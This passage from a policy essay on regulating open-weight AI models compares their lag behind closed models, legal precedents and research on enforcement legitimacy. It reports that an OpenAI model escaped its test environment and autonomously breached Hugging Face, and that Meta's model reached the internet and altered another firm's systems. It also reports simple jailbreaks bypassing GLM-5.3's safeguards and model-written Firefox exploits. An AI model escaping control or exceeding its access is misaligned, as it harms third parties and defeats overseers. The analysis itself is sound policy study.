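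The company agreed with the open letter that open weights widen access and strengthen competition. It disputed the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Its counterexample to the second claim is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccine campaign takes years. The second claim is more plausible in computer security, because a defender can use the same model to find a flaw and fix it. Even there, the defender has to get every user to install the fix, because an attacker can exploit the flaw against anyone who has not.

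In November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on how much American companies rely on Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. Companies choose the Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The chairs call this reliance a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend keeping the Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

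This condition is narrower than the ban that officials reportedly discussed in July, and easier to enforce, because the government can write it into its contracts and check whether contractors comply. It would reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers but would not keep the models from hackers.

### What governments have enacted

| Place | In force by early December 2026 | Voluntary, unenforced or only proposed |
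|---|---|---|
| United States | California's safety law for developers of the most advanced models | The 2025 rule on closed weights (unenforced); federal cyber review before release (voluntary); limits on Chinese models (proposed) |
| European Union | Duties for makers of general-purpose models, and stricter ones where a model poses "systemic risk" | |
| China | Security assessment and registration before a company offers a model to the public | Limits on publishing weights (no decision yet) |

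No federal law stops American developers from publishing model weights, and none imposes a general ban on American companies using Chinese ones. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary review in which the government can test a new model's hacking ability before release. The review reportedly did not cover open models, at least at first, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

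State laws may not apply to the main Chinese developers either. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires safety plans and incident reports from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). CAISI estimates that Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and had doubled every year since 2022. At that rate, Z.ai would not pass $500 million until 2028.

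The EU's AI Act partly exempts open-source models. Their makers do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, so one that bars commercial use does not qualify. The exemption does not apply to a model with systemic risk, whose maker must assess its dangers, test it against attack and report serious incidents. Regulators have been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

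The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the American rule, but it is above Epoch's estimates for the leading open-weight models up to January 2026. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b each took between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it must decide on each model individually. Until it does so, the makers of these models can claim the exemption if their licences are open enough.

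China regulates services most strictly. A company there must pass a security assessment and register its model before offering it to the public, and companies had registered more than 700 models by the end of 2025. The government has not stopped companies from publishing weights, although Webster has no doubt that it could. The day after Kimi K3's release, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source, and also called for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster takes this to mean that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two aims.

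Webster's account of Beijing's motives suggests that its policy of allowing open releases could change. Open models win Chinese companies users, investors and goodwill abroad, and companies that are short of chips can let others pay to run the models. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end the policy, because the state already monitors the platforms where they would have to organise. A serious cyberattack on Chinese interests is more likely to end it. If Beijing did stop new releases, open-weight models might fall further behind.

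### How far behind open-weight models are

The preparation time that access rules provide is the lag between closed models and open-weight ones. Researchers can measure it by picking a test score s and comparing two dates:

lag(s) = date the first open-weight model reached s − date the first closed model reached s.

For example, OpenAI released o1-preview, a closed model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 matched several of its scores on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months for those scores. A simpler method is to take one open-weight model and find the closed model that performed about as well. Epoch's findings in the table come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and its May index, and the British findings come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

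| Measurement | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, October 2025 | about 3 |
| Epoch AI, general index, average from January to May 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI, overall ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI, hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated network attacks, GLM-5.2 | just under 7 |
| Epoch AI, hacking index, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
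| Nine public benchmarks combined, 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| Eight private benchmarks combined, 2026 | 8 to 10 |

The largest difference is between public and private tests. Developers can train a model, on purpose or by accident, on questions that anyone can read, and its score then overstates its ability. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this. On a public test of fixing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 87. On a private test that CAISI wrote, the scores were 42 and 61. Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but on the private test it did much worse than the older Opus 4.6.

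Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through other hosting companies, and a model scores lower if the host sets it up badly. The true lag for ordinary work is probably between the public and private estimates, but closer to the private one, because companies give models tasks that nobody trained them to pass.

Epoch finds a longer lag for hacking than for general ability, while CAISI finds the reverse. AISI's results suggest that task length may matter more than subject. GLM-5.2 matched a model four months older on 70 short tasks, but on long simulated attacks it matched only a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the result from the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

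Every estimate of the lag depends on when it is measured. The lag is shortest on the day a strong open-weight model appears, then grows by a month each month until the next release. These methods also leave out scores that no open-weight model has reached yet. In April 2026, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded, and AISI warns that its estimate does not show whether open-weight models will match them as quickly. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* reports that Z.ai's founder told Elon Musk in June that open-weight models would equal Fable 5 before 2027, which would be a lag of less than seven months.

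A lag measured in months can also understate the difference in ability. Epoch's average lag of four months corresponded to a gap of eight points on its index, the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Open-weight models were this far behind because closed models improved so fast in early 2026.

Estimates differ on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for hacking through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months for the models of spring 2026, but Epoch's estimate of the general lag grew slightly. On the combined public and private benchmarks, the lag was shortest in January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the gap narrowed during three years of chip controls, which may be true of the whole period but is doubtful for the last two years. A regulator would be unwise to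 count on more than about six months, and some abilities will probably arrive sooner.

People without expensive hardware wait longer to run comparable models on their own computers. Running the largest open-weight models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of equipment, though anyone can rent it by the hour. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for comparable older closed models. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for a home computer with a good graphics card matched the best models released no more than a year earlier.

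A model that trails by half a year can still do serious damage if defenders are slow. Mozilla publishes the code of its Firefox security fixes before it sends users the update that contains them. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could work out from such a fix which flaw it repaired and write a working attack on browsers that had not yet been updated. It did this for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks would have needed only one click from the victim.

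## How the regimes weakened, and how far the precedents apply to AI

The US export rules on AI models are less than two years old, and most laws on AI-generated sexual images are even newer. The four older bans are the best evidence of how these rules will fare over time.

| Regime | What it banned | What officials or owners could still control after copying began | Whom enforcement turned to next | How the rule ended or stands |
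|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music and film | Copying without the owner's permission | Companies that ran or promoted file-sharing services | About 35,000 individuals, then pirate sites and internet providers | Kept, but rarely enforced against individuals |
| Encryption | Exporting strong encryption without a licence | Products of large American software companies | Product makers, whom officials pressed to build in access | Mostly repealed in 2000 |
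| Gun files | Exporting or sharing files ready for a printer | Kits with unfinished gun parts, and new printers | Kit sellers, then printer makers | Kept, with the main effort moved to kits and printers |
| Alcohol and drugs | Making and selling, and for most drugs possessing | Ingredients, shops and, to some extent, price | Suppliers and users together | Repealed for alcohol, and for cannabis in about half the US states; kept for most other drugs |
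| AI sexual images | Publishing, making or holding certain images, and some tools | App stores, payment firms, hosts and platforms | Platforms, tool sellers and users who shared images | In force and expanding, but rarely enforced against people who share nothing |
| Language models | Sending the most capable closed weights abroad (2025); foreigners' use of two closed models (2026) | Closed services, chips and government contracts | One American developer | 2025 rule unenforced; 2026 order lifted after 18 days |

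### Whether the regimes follow one sequence

Such bans plausibly decay in four stages. Enforcers first try to stop whoever makes or first publishes the banned thing. Once copies spread, they turn to intermediaries and then to individual users. Finally, they keep the rule as a statement of disapproval but seldom apply it.

Copyright comes closest to this. The studios sued over DeCSS, the record companies closed Napster and Grokster, and suits against individuals followed. The industry then went back to targeting intermediaries, seeking blocks on pirate sites and suing the internet provider Cox, because suing individuals had made it unpopular and had stopped very little copying. In the United States the ban on home copying is now largely symbolic.

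The encryption controls ended at a much earlier stage. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years without charging him, and the government lifted most of the controls before it had pursued many individuals. It likely lifted them because they burdened companies that obeyed them, while people who ignored them lost nothing. Netscape and Microsoft risked losing sales to foreign companies such as Brokat, and they could lobby Congress.

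Drug prohibition hardly fits this pattern. Police arrested suppliers and users in the same years, and the number of Americans behind bars for drug offences rose tenfold between 1980 and 2019, so the law was far more than symbolic. Alcohol and cannabis bans ended by repeal while police were still making arrests.

In the gun-file case, the State Department acted against the original publisher within three days. Enforcement then mostly ignored the websites that hosted copies and shifted to other goods, first gun kits and now 3D printers. New Jersey did not make it an offence for unlicensed people to possess the files until 2026.

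The laws on AI-generated sexual images came too late to control the source, so legislators targeted platforms, sellers and users at about the same time. With language models, the Commerce Department has acted only at the source, and only on closed models. Its 2025 rule went unenforced without regulation first shifting to platforms, sellers or users.

So only copyright follows the sequence, and even there enforcement later returned to an earlier stage. The cases fit a looser pattern better. Enforcement tends to end up targeting parties that can be located and have something to lose, such as Polymer80, Civitai or Anthropic. A rule is also likely to be dropped early if it burdens organised businesses that obey it.

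For that reason, encryption is probably a better guide than copyright to a possible US ban on Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb and DoorDash would have to replace software they rely on and could lobby against the ban. I expect such a ban would be narrowed long before prosecutors charged many individuals, unless a serious attack first increased political support for it.

### How AI differs from the older cases

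People could play a pirated song on equipment they already owned, but running a large language model takes much more. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights (Sivesind 2026, *Alert*). At two bytes each, they fill about 1.5 terabytes, which matches the size of the file Z.ai published. A top graphics card for a home computer holds around 32 gigabytes, so the full model would need nearly 50 of them. Storing each number in half a byte reduces that to about a dozen cards, usually with some loss of quality.

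The largest models are more like gun files than songs because they need special hardware, but users can rent it, and one of AISI's long simulated attacks with GLM-5.2 cost only about $46. Cheaper models also follow the large ones. The jyn.dev post *a year to fix security* warns that with GLM 5.3-flash, dangerous hacking ability is available to anyone. The need for hardware therefore slows private use and gives rental companies some control, but it does not stop a determined person.

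AI differs more sharply in how few organisations can build a leading language model. One unemployed programmer did most of the work on BitTorrent, and Australian volunteers put strong encryption back into Netscape's browser within a day. Nobody can train a leading model that way. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI and US national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release powerful systems with open weights. Governments could negotiate with seven companies, or at least with the state that regulates them. But an agreement would have to cover all of them, because if six stop publishing, everyone can still download the seventh company's model.

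Nuclear controls also depend on a small number of suppliers, but those suppliers can withhold the enriched uranium or plutonium that every bomb needs. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that AI has no equivalent. Chips come closest, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced ones and depends on machines from a single supplier, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of restricted chips into China, Chinese manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. On this view, export controls only buy time.

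Anthropic has more confidence in chip controls. It says that China makes too few chips of its own to build models more powerful than America's, and that controls would also hold back training outside the reach of US law. The two positions are partly compatible, because chip controls could keep Chinese developers behind for many years while only delaying when they gain each ability.

Models also go out of date, unlike songs and gun files. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a set of long hacking tasks. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero on them at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and the open-weight Kimi K3 has since done so too.

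The ageing of open-weight models helps where attackers and defenders compete, because a defender with a newer closed model can look for the flaws that an older open-weight model would find and fix them first. It helps much less where the danger is a fixed task. A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen could still do so after ten better models had come out. The AI Frontiers commentary contrasts nuclear weapons, which a state either has or lacks, with AI, whose strategic value rises by degrees. That seems right for rivalry between states, but a particular kind of misuse may well have a capability threshold.

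### When one success is enough

The harm from piracy and from most drug use adds up across many people, so a ban that halves the number of users removes a good part of it. If a single success is enough to cause a disaster, the same reduction may still fail to prevent one.

Here is an invented example. Suppose N people are willing and able to misuse a model, and each has a chance q of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster is

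1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

Let q be 0.1 per cent.

| Capable misusers (N) | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | over 99.99 per cent |
| 1,000 | about 63 per cent |
| 100 | about 10 per cent |
| 10 | about 1 per cent |

If there are 1,000 misusers at the start, a rule that stops nine in ten of them cuts the risk from 63 per cent to 10 per cent. Anyone who dismisses a rule because some people will evade it overlooks this large reduction.

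With 10,000 misusers at the start, the same rule still leaves 1,000 of them and a 63 per cent chance of disaster. Cutting the risk to 1 per cent would mean stopping 9,990 of the 10,000. None of the six regimes came close to that.

The rule also becomes less effective as misusers accumulate and models improve. If 100 new misusers got past the rule every year, the chance of at least one disaster over ten years would be back at 63 per cent. If better models raised each person's chance of success from 0.1 to 1 per cent, 100 misusers would create the same 63 per cent chance at once.

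The example also assumes that all misusers are equally dangerous, but the bans on legal highs and pirate sites mostly put off casual users. If 10 of the 1,000 were experts with a 5 per cent chance each, and the other 990 were amateurs with a 0.05 per cent chance each, the total risk would still be about 63 per cent. A rule that stopped every amateur and no expert would stop 99 per cent of the misusers, but the risk would fall only to 40 per cent.

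How much this matters for AI depends on whom the models help most. A rule that deters amateurs removes most of the danger the models added if they mainly turn amateurs into capable attackers, but little of it if they mainly make experts faster. Nobody knows N or q for any real weapon. Real attempts would also not be independent, because one publicised success would teach and encourage others.

### Does wide access help attackers or defenders?

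The arithmetic so far leaves out the value of open models for defence. More than 200 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026). They concede that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. They add that relying on only a few closed models creates single points of failure. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud computing or products built on open models, so a ban would cost them money.

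A break-in earlier that month supports their case. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI system ran from start to finish, and that the company detected and analysed largely with its own AI. The company first asked leading AI models to help with the analysis, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it turned to Z.ai's GLM, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The intruder was an OpenAI model that had escaped from its test environment during a hacking benchmark, and no human directed the attack, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, and it signed the letter, but the blocked analysis was a real problem. A closed model with fewer safeguards for known defenders, such as Mythos 5, might also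 have solved it.

Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that defenders generally gain more from AI than attackers do, because they far outnumber attackers, own far more computing power and can test their software before releasing it. Saxe also argues that AI adds less to what skilled attackers can do, since they can already get into any organisation they choose, and that criminals have had AI tools for deceiving people for several years without transforming their methods.

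The point about skilled attackers is weaker than it looks, because they cannot attack everyone at once. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that the shortage of skilled labour has long protected ordinary targets, because attackers kept their tailored work for valuable victims and sent everyone else generic attacks. An AI agent can tailor attacks on thousands of targets and make money even if very few succeed. At AISI's $46 an attempt, an attack that worked on one network in 200 would cost $9,200 per success, far less than many ransoms, though this excludes the cost of first getting into each network.

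Defenders do have an advantage, because they can start fixing a flaw as soon as they find it, while an attacker also has to turn it into a working attack. Open-weight models have caught up faster at finding flaws than at building attacks. Sivesind reports that GLM-5.2 roughly matched the restricted Mythos at spotting flaws in targeted tests, but CAISI found it far behind at building attacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that trusted defenders used their early access to Mythos to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. But the gap narrowed quickly, and within five months Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks on its own.

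Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude. A competitor's test deserves some suspicion, but outside evidence points the same way. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch's attacks on Firefox, which no provider's safeguards stopped.

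The Firefox experiment is useful to both sides. Each successful attack took the model 12 to 48 hours, but Epoch spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including early tests and an offline copy of the conditions a real attacker would face. It spent about as much on Chrome and failed. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported it, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, so the experiment left Firefox safer. Ament and colleagues make no claim about who gains overall.

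By June, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round GLM-5.2's safeguards, a security consultant told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). But in mid-September, Sanabria (*There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, 2026) saw no rise in attacks that use zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. He attributes this to criminals still making good money from flaws that are several years old, which leaves them no reason to look for new ones.

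A few weeks later Nathan Lambert, whose newsletter Interconnects signed the open letter, wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and little had visibly changed. Then came a run of critical flaws in widely used software, which people called "Black October", and a rise in reported hacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely keeps to his view but admits he is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word for a costly and turbulent period.

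Black October is ambiguous evidence, because a flood of reported flaws may mean that defenders are working hard. But it still creates work for every organisation that has to install the fixes. Wide access probably helps those who can fix their software within days, such as browser makers, and hurts the many hospitals, councils and small firms that take months. I guess defenders will come out ahead eventually, but the burden until then will fall on people who had no say in the release.

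The signatories do not mention biology, where Anthropic's point about slow vaccine campaigns is strongest. Anthropic cites even Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines, as evidence that defence takes years. Its fear of AI-made epidemics is unproven, and in 2025 the AI Frontiers commentary considered it uncertain whether AI's help with such weapons was a real or a hypothetical danger. But with or without AI, protecting people takes longer than protecting computers, because a software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight and nobody can vaccinate millions of people that fast.

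The two sides therefore disagree about when to act as well as who gains. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Anthropic wants every sufficiently capable model tested before release. Waiting for evidence is defensible for most hacking, because the harm is spread over many incidents and companies can learn from the early ones. But the first demonstrated harm from a man-made epidemic could be the disaster itself, and by then nobody could recall the model's weights.

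## Does selective enforcement cost AI rules their legitimacy?

In all six regimes, enforcement ended up falling on whoever the authorities could reach. If people resent that, they may become less willing to obey. The danger is greatest where copying has made punishment unlikely, and a small addition to Becker's model shows why. Let L be the sum that a person would want before breaking a rule they think they ought to obey. That person breaks the rule when

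B > p × F + L.

Suppose L falls by $300 because people come to see a rule as unfair. If the authorities catch half of all violators, they can make up the loss by raising the penalty by $600. If they catch one violator in 2,000, they have to raise it by $600,000. A regime that rarely catches anyone therefore depends heavily on people's respect for it. It is also the most likely to look unfair, because it punishes so few violators.

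### Three ways of choosing whom to punish

Authorities that cannot punish everyone often start with whoever is easiest to find. When record companies sued file sharers, they sued people whose shared folders their investigators could see. Those people had broken the rule, but so had millions of others, so a lawsuit looked like bad luck. This approach also rewards hiding, because a company that registers, keeps logs and answers official letters is easier to punish than one that does none of those things.

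Authorities can instead target the most harmful violations first. American officials did roughly this in 1995, when they closed the two big suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients. Most violators still go unpunished, but officials can defend their choice in public, and even the target may accept that someone had to come first. This should weaken the rules' legitimacy only slightly, as long as people trust the officials' ranking of harms.

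Some authorities punish people or companies they dislike and leave others alone for the same conduct. This probably damages a rule's legitimacy the most, because the rule then looks like a pretext and anyone who might fall out of favour has reason to worry.

Outsiders often can't tell why a rule is enforced against some people and not others. A Black American arrested for cannabis cannot know whether police bias or heavier patrols led to the arrest. If an authority publishes its enforcement priorities in advance, people can at least check its choices against them.

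### Whether fair treatment makes people obey

Much of the research on this goes back to Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone in 1984 about the police, the courts and their own law-breaking, and surveyed 804 of them again a year later. People who considered the authorities legitimate were more likely to obey the law. That view depended less on whether they had won their case than on whether the police and courts were neutral and honest, let them state their views and treated them with respect. Researchers call this kind of fair treatment procedural justice.

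Surveying the same people twice shows whether a change in someone's attitude goes with a change in their behaviour. But Hamilton (1991), in *Understanding Legal Compliance*, a mostly admiring review, reports that only 291 people in the second round had had dealings with the police or courts in which they had something at stake. Hamilton thought the findings about change over time most needed replicating. Hamilton also questions whether fair procedure is always enough, since people facing a potato shortage may not be satisfied with the freedom to complain about it.

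Other researchers have since repeated the work many times. *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law* (Walters and Bolger, 2018) pooled correlations from 64 studies covering 95 groups of people. A correlation of 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect link. The last column of the table converts each correlation into a share of people, assuming scores follow a bell curve. With no link, the share would be 50 per cent.

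| First measure | Second measure | Pooled correlation | Of people in the top half on the first measure, share also in the top half on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the authorities act fairly | Belief that they are legitimate | 0.47 | 66% |
| Belief that they are legitimate | Obeying the law | 0.14 | 54% |
| Belief that they act fairly | Obeying the law | 0.10 | 53% |

People who think the authorities act fairly usually think them legitimate too, but people who hold either belief are not much more likely to obey. In the studies that followed people over time, belief in legitimacy still predicted obedience, but belief in fair treatment did not reliably improve the prediction. The results also varied a lot between studies. The fairness measures combine neutrality with respect and a chance to take part, so the figures do not isolate the effect of selective enforcement.

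The link is weak, and it may also run the other way. Someone who already breaks the law may justify it by calling the police unfair. Walters and Bolger describe earlier research by Walters on 18-year-old men with long histories of delinquency. The men's belief in legitimacy at 18 predicted their views on fair treatment at 19, but their views on fair treatment at 18 did not predict their belief in legitimacy at 19.

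Nagin and Telep's main objection is that nobody has shown that treating people fairly makes them obey the law more and so reduces crime. They argued this in 2017 and reached a similar conclusion in 2020, after many more studies, in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*. They found encouraging signs that training changes police officers' attitudes and that some community policing improves citizens' views of the police, but neither finding shows that crime fell. They still recommend fair treatment for its own sake. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* adds that research has given little support to the idea that people care more about fair procedure than fair outcomes.

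Nagin and Telep are most sceptical about crimes against people and property, which most people avoid because they think they are wrong. Few people feel strongly that missing a reporting deadline or exceeding a licence threshold is wrong, so compliance with AI rules may depend more on respect for the authority behind them. This is a guess, because the evidence comes mostly from policing.

### Whether one unjust law weakens others

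Experiments can show cause more directly than surveys. In *Flouting the Law* (2005), Nadler gave 98 students six newspaper stories, three of them about laws on the seizure of property linked to crime, taxation of the middle class, and landlords' searches of tenants' homes without a warrant. Some students, chosen at random, read versions that stressed the laws' benefits, and the others read versions that stressed their injustice. In what the students believed was a separate study, a different researcher then asked how likely they were to commit eight common offences, such as parking illegally, speeding and copying software.

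Students who had read about unjust laws were more willing to break unrelated laws. The difference was 0.41 standard deviations, meaning the average student in that group was more willing than about 66 per cent of the other group. Among individual offences, the difference was clearest for copying software.

The overall result, however, was barely statistically significant. Nadler also measured students' stated intentions shortly after they read the stories, and nobody knows whether the effect would last a week. In two further experiments, mock jurors became readier to ignore the law after learning of someone who had escaped a punishment most people thought was deserved. Those experiments are closer to the complaint about selective enforcement, because the injustice was that someone went unpunished.

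### Harsh enforcement and attitudes to copyright

The experiments closest to the AI case concern file sharing. Depoorter and Vanneste (2005), in *Norms and Enforcement*, found that tougher enforcement made experienced file sharers more opposed to copyright, and that they downloaded more whenever enforcement lapsed. People who had never shared files did not turn against copyright, but hearing about enforcement strengthened their belief that everyone else was downloading.

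Depoorter, Van Hiel and Vanneste (2011), in *Copyright Backlash*, then tested 404 students who had already downloaded illegally. Rando Casermeiro (2019) describes the two experiments. The first told students that the fine was either $20 or $20,000 and that the chance of being caught was either 0.1 or 20 per cent. The second compared two combinations:

$50 × 20 per cent = $10, and

$10,000 × 0.1 per cent = $10.

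In Becker's model these are the same threat to anyone who is indifferent to risk.

Raising either the fine or the chance of being fined made students more hostile to copyright, especially the heaviest downloaders, and raising both made them more hostile still. A large fine with a low chance of being imposed also deterred some students from downloading. Depoorter and colleagues conclude that tougher enforcement will be counterproductive. But the deterrent effect they found, though modest, is in tension with that conclusion, and a record company might gladly accept more resentment in return for less copying.

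The result on the odds of being caught is more relevant to selective enforcement. Catching more violators makes punishment less a matter of luck, so if students had objected mainly to the luck, higher odds of detection should have improved their attitudes.

In *Copyright Alert Enforcement*, Depoorter and Van Hiel (2015) studied 455 students between 2011 and 2015, each of whom read a press clipping about one way of enforcing copyright. The clippings covered the record industry's lawsuits, a $1.5 million jury award, companies that sue file sharers for profit, and a newer American scheme of warning letters from internet providers. The letters reached far more people than the lawsuits and carried almost no penalty. Students disapproved of the letters as much as the lawsuits, and were more inclined to call the letters unjust and disproportionate.

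Depoorter and Van Hiel think this is because the letters made people feel watched. They also found that most students saw nothing immoral in illegal downloading, which may explain more. Applying a rule evenly doesn't give people who reject it a reason to accept it. Evenly enforcing a ban on running certain AI models at home would also require far more intrusive monitoring than sending warning letters does.

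Reactions to a threat can also differ between groups. *Study finds anti-piracy messages backfire, especially for men* (2024) describes research in which Kate Whitman of the University of Portsmouth and colleagues showed 962 adults one of three real anti-piracy messages, two of them threatening. The threatening messages cut women's intention to pirate by more than half but raised men's by 18 per cent, according to TechSpot's *Anti-piracy warnings have the opposite effect on men, new study says*.

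Nearly all these experiments measure intentions, and many rely on students. Rando Casermeiro lists 11 studies of deterrence and copyright, which have conflicting findings on whether punishment works at all. Where researchers also asked about friends' behaviour, guilt or personal ethics, those factors explained more than the threat of punishment did.

For AI, that suggests that how much selective enforcement damages a rule's legitimacy depends on how people already regard the banned conduct. Hardly anybody outside offender groups thinks it acceptable to make sexual images of children, so prosecuting only the few offenders whom police can find is unlikely to make the law look illegitimate. Selective enforcement is more likely to make a ban on running downloaded models with their refusals removed look illegitimate, because many programmers consider this a legitimate use of their own computers,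 much as students felt about copying music.

### The case for enforcing a rule some of the time

Police ignore most speeding and tax inspectors check few returns, yet most people do not conclude that speed limits and taxes are illegitimate. A regulator with a limited budget has to choose which violations to pursue, either by sensible priorities or at random. The judge in the DeCSS case likewise thought that other people's violations did not excuse the publisher being sued.

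A rule can also influence people who run no risk of punishment. Nadler summarises two versions of this argument. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a law can strengthen a good habit by stating it, as laws on cleaning up after dogs may do even where nobody enforces them. Richard McAdams suggests that smokers might learn from a smoking ban that most people now object to smoke, and put out their cigarettes to avoid complaints from people nearby, with little need for the police to act.

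McAdams's explanation depends on other people being present, as they are when someone smokes in a restaurant but not when someone runs a model on a home computer. Rules on AI should therefore have more influence in companies, universities and public repositories, where colleagues can see what a person uses and publishes. Nadler (2017), in *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups*, argues that the law generally influences people through the groups they belong to. Hospital staff may come to see using an unsafe model as unprofessional because the law restricts it, while members of a forum devoted to removing safeguards may treat the restriction as a reason to use the model.

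Publicizing enforcement can also backfire. Dan Kahan, another legal scholar, has argued that a well-advertised crackdown on tax cheats can suggest that everyone cheats, and so lead more people to cheat. The non-sharers in Depoorter and Vanneste's study drew a similar conclusion about how common downloading was.

Officials can also abuse a rule that has gone unenforced. The unenforced 2025 rule on closed model weights deters very little, but a later official could revive it against a single company. A rarely used law on dog mess can hardly do the same damage, because nobody has much to gain by enforcing it against a particular dog owner.

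### Companies that comply and models that escape

There is little direct evidence on how selective enforcement affects obedience to AI rules. None of the experiments above involved AI, and the British poll on making "uncensored" AI safe by design measured support for a rule, not readiness to obey it. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that in the summer of 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, asked the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI. Those employees would have to live with the resulting rules, so the petition suggests that some of the industry accepts the aim. But people who opposed the idea had no reason to sign, so the petition doesn't show how common that view is.

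The most common fairness complaint about AI rules is that they burden companies that comply while downloadable models escape them. The complaint covers both cases where officials cannot reach the people who use or publish a model and cases where they have chosen to exempt it.

The American government's voluntary review of new models seems to be selective by choice. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objects that the review apparently leaves out every model with published weights, whether Chinese or American. MacCarthy considers the review voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls.

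MacCarthy's best example is Meta. During a security test, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exemption, the open version would skip the review that the closed version would face, even though Meta could withdraw only the closed one. Free copying does not justify this difference, because officials could hold Meta to the rules in either case and could test the model before release. Severity of harm does not justify it either.

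Supporters of the exemption say that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around closed models' safeguards through distillation or fine-tuning, but this is a weak answer because developers can often detect and stop such attempts on their own services. A better answer is that reviewers can also measure what a model can do without its safeguards, which is most useful to know before a release that can't be reversed.

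Critics also complain that a ban on dangerous open models would bind only the law-abiding, because officials cannot reach everyone else. MacCarthy compares this to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, and notes that governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child abuse images anyway. Copyright is a poor example, because the suits against file sharers achieved little. But MacCarthy is right that most people would look for a banned model on a site like Hugging Face or run it on a rented server, and American law applies to the companies that run those sites and rent out those servers.

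Laws also normally bind those within their territory and not their competitors abroad. An American factory has to obey American pollution laws that a foreign one does not. Factory owners seldom say that this entitles them to pollute, though they often ask for a tariff. The AI equivalent of a tariff would be a condition on access to the American market. Without one, careful companies bear a real burden, as OpenAI's delay of gpt-oss for extra testing showed.

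### The order against Anthropic

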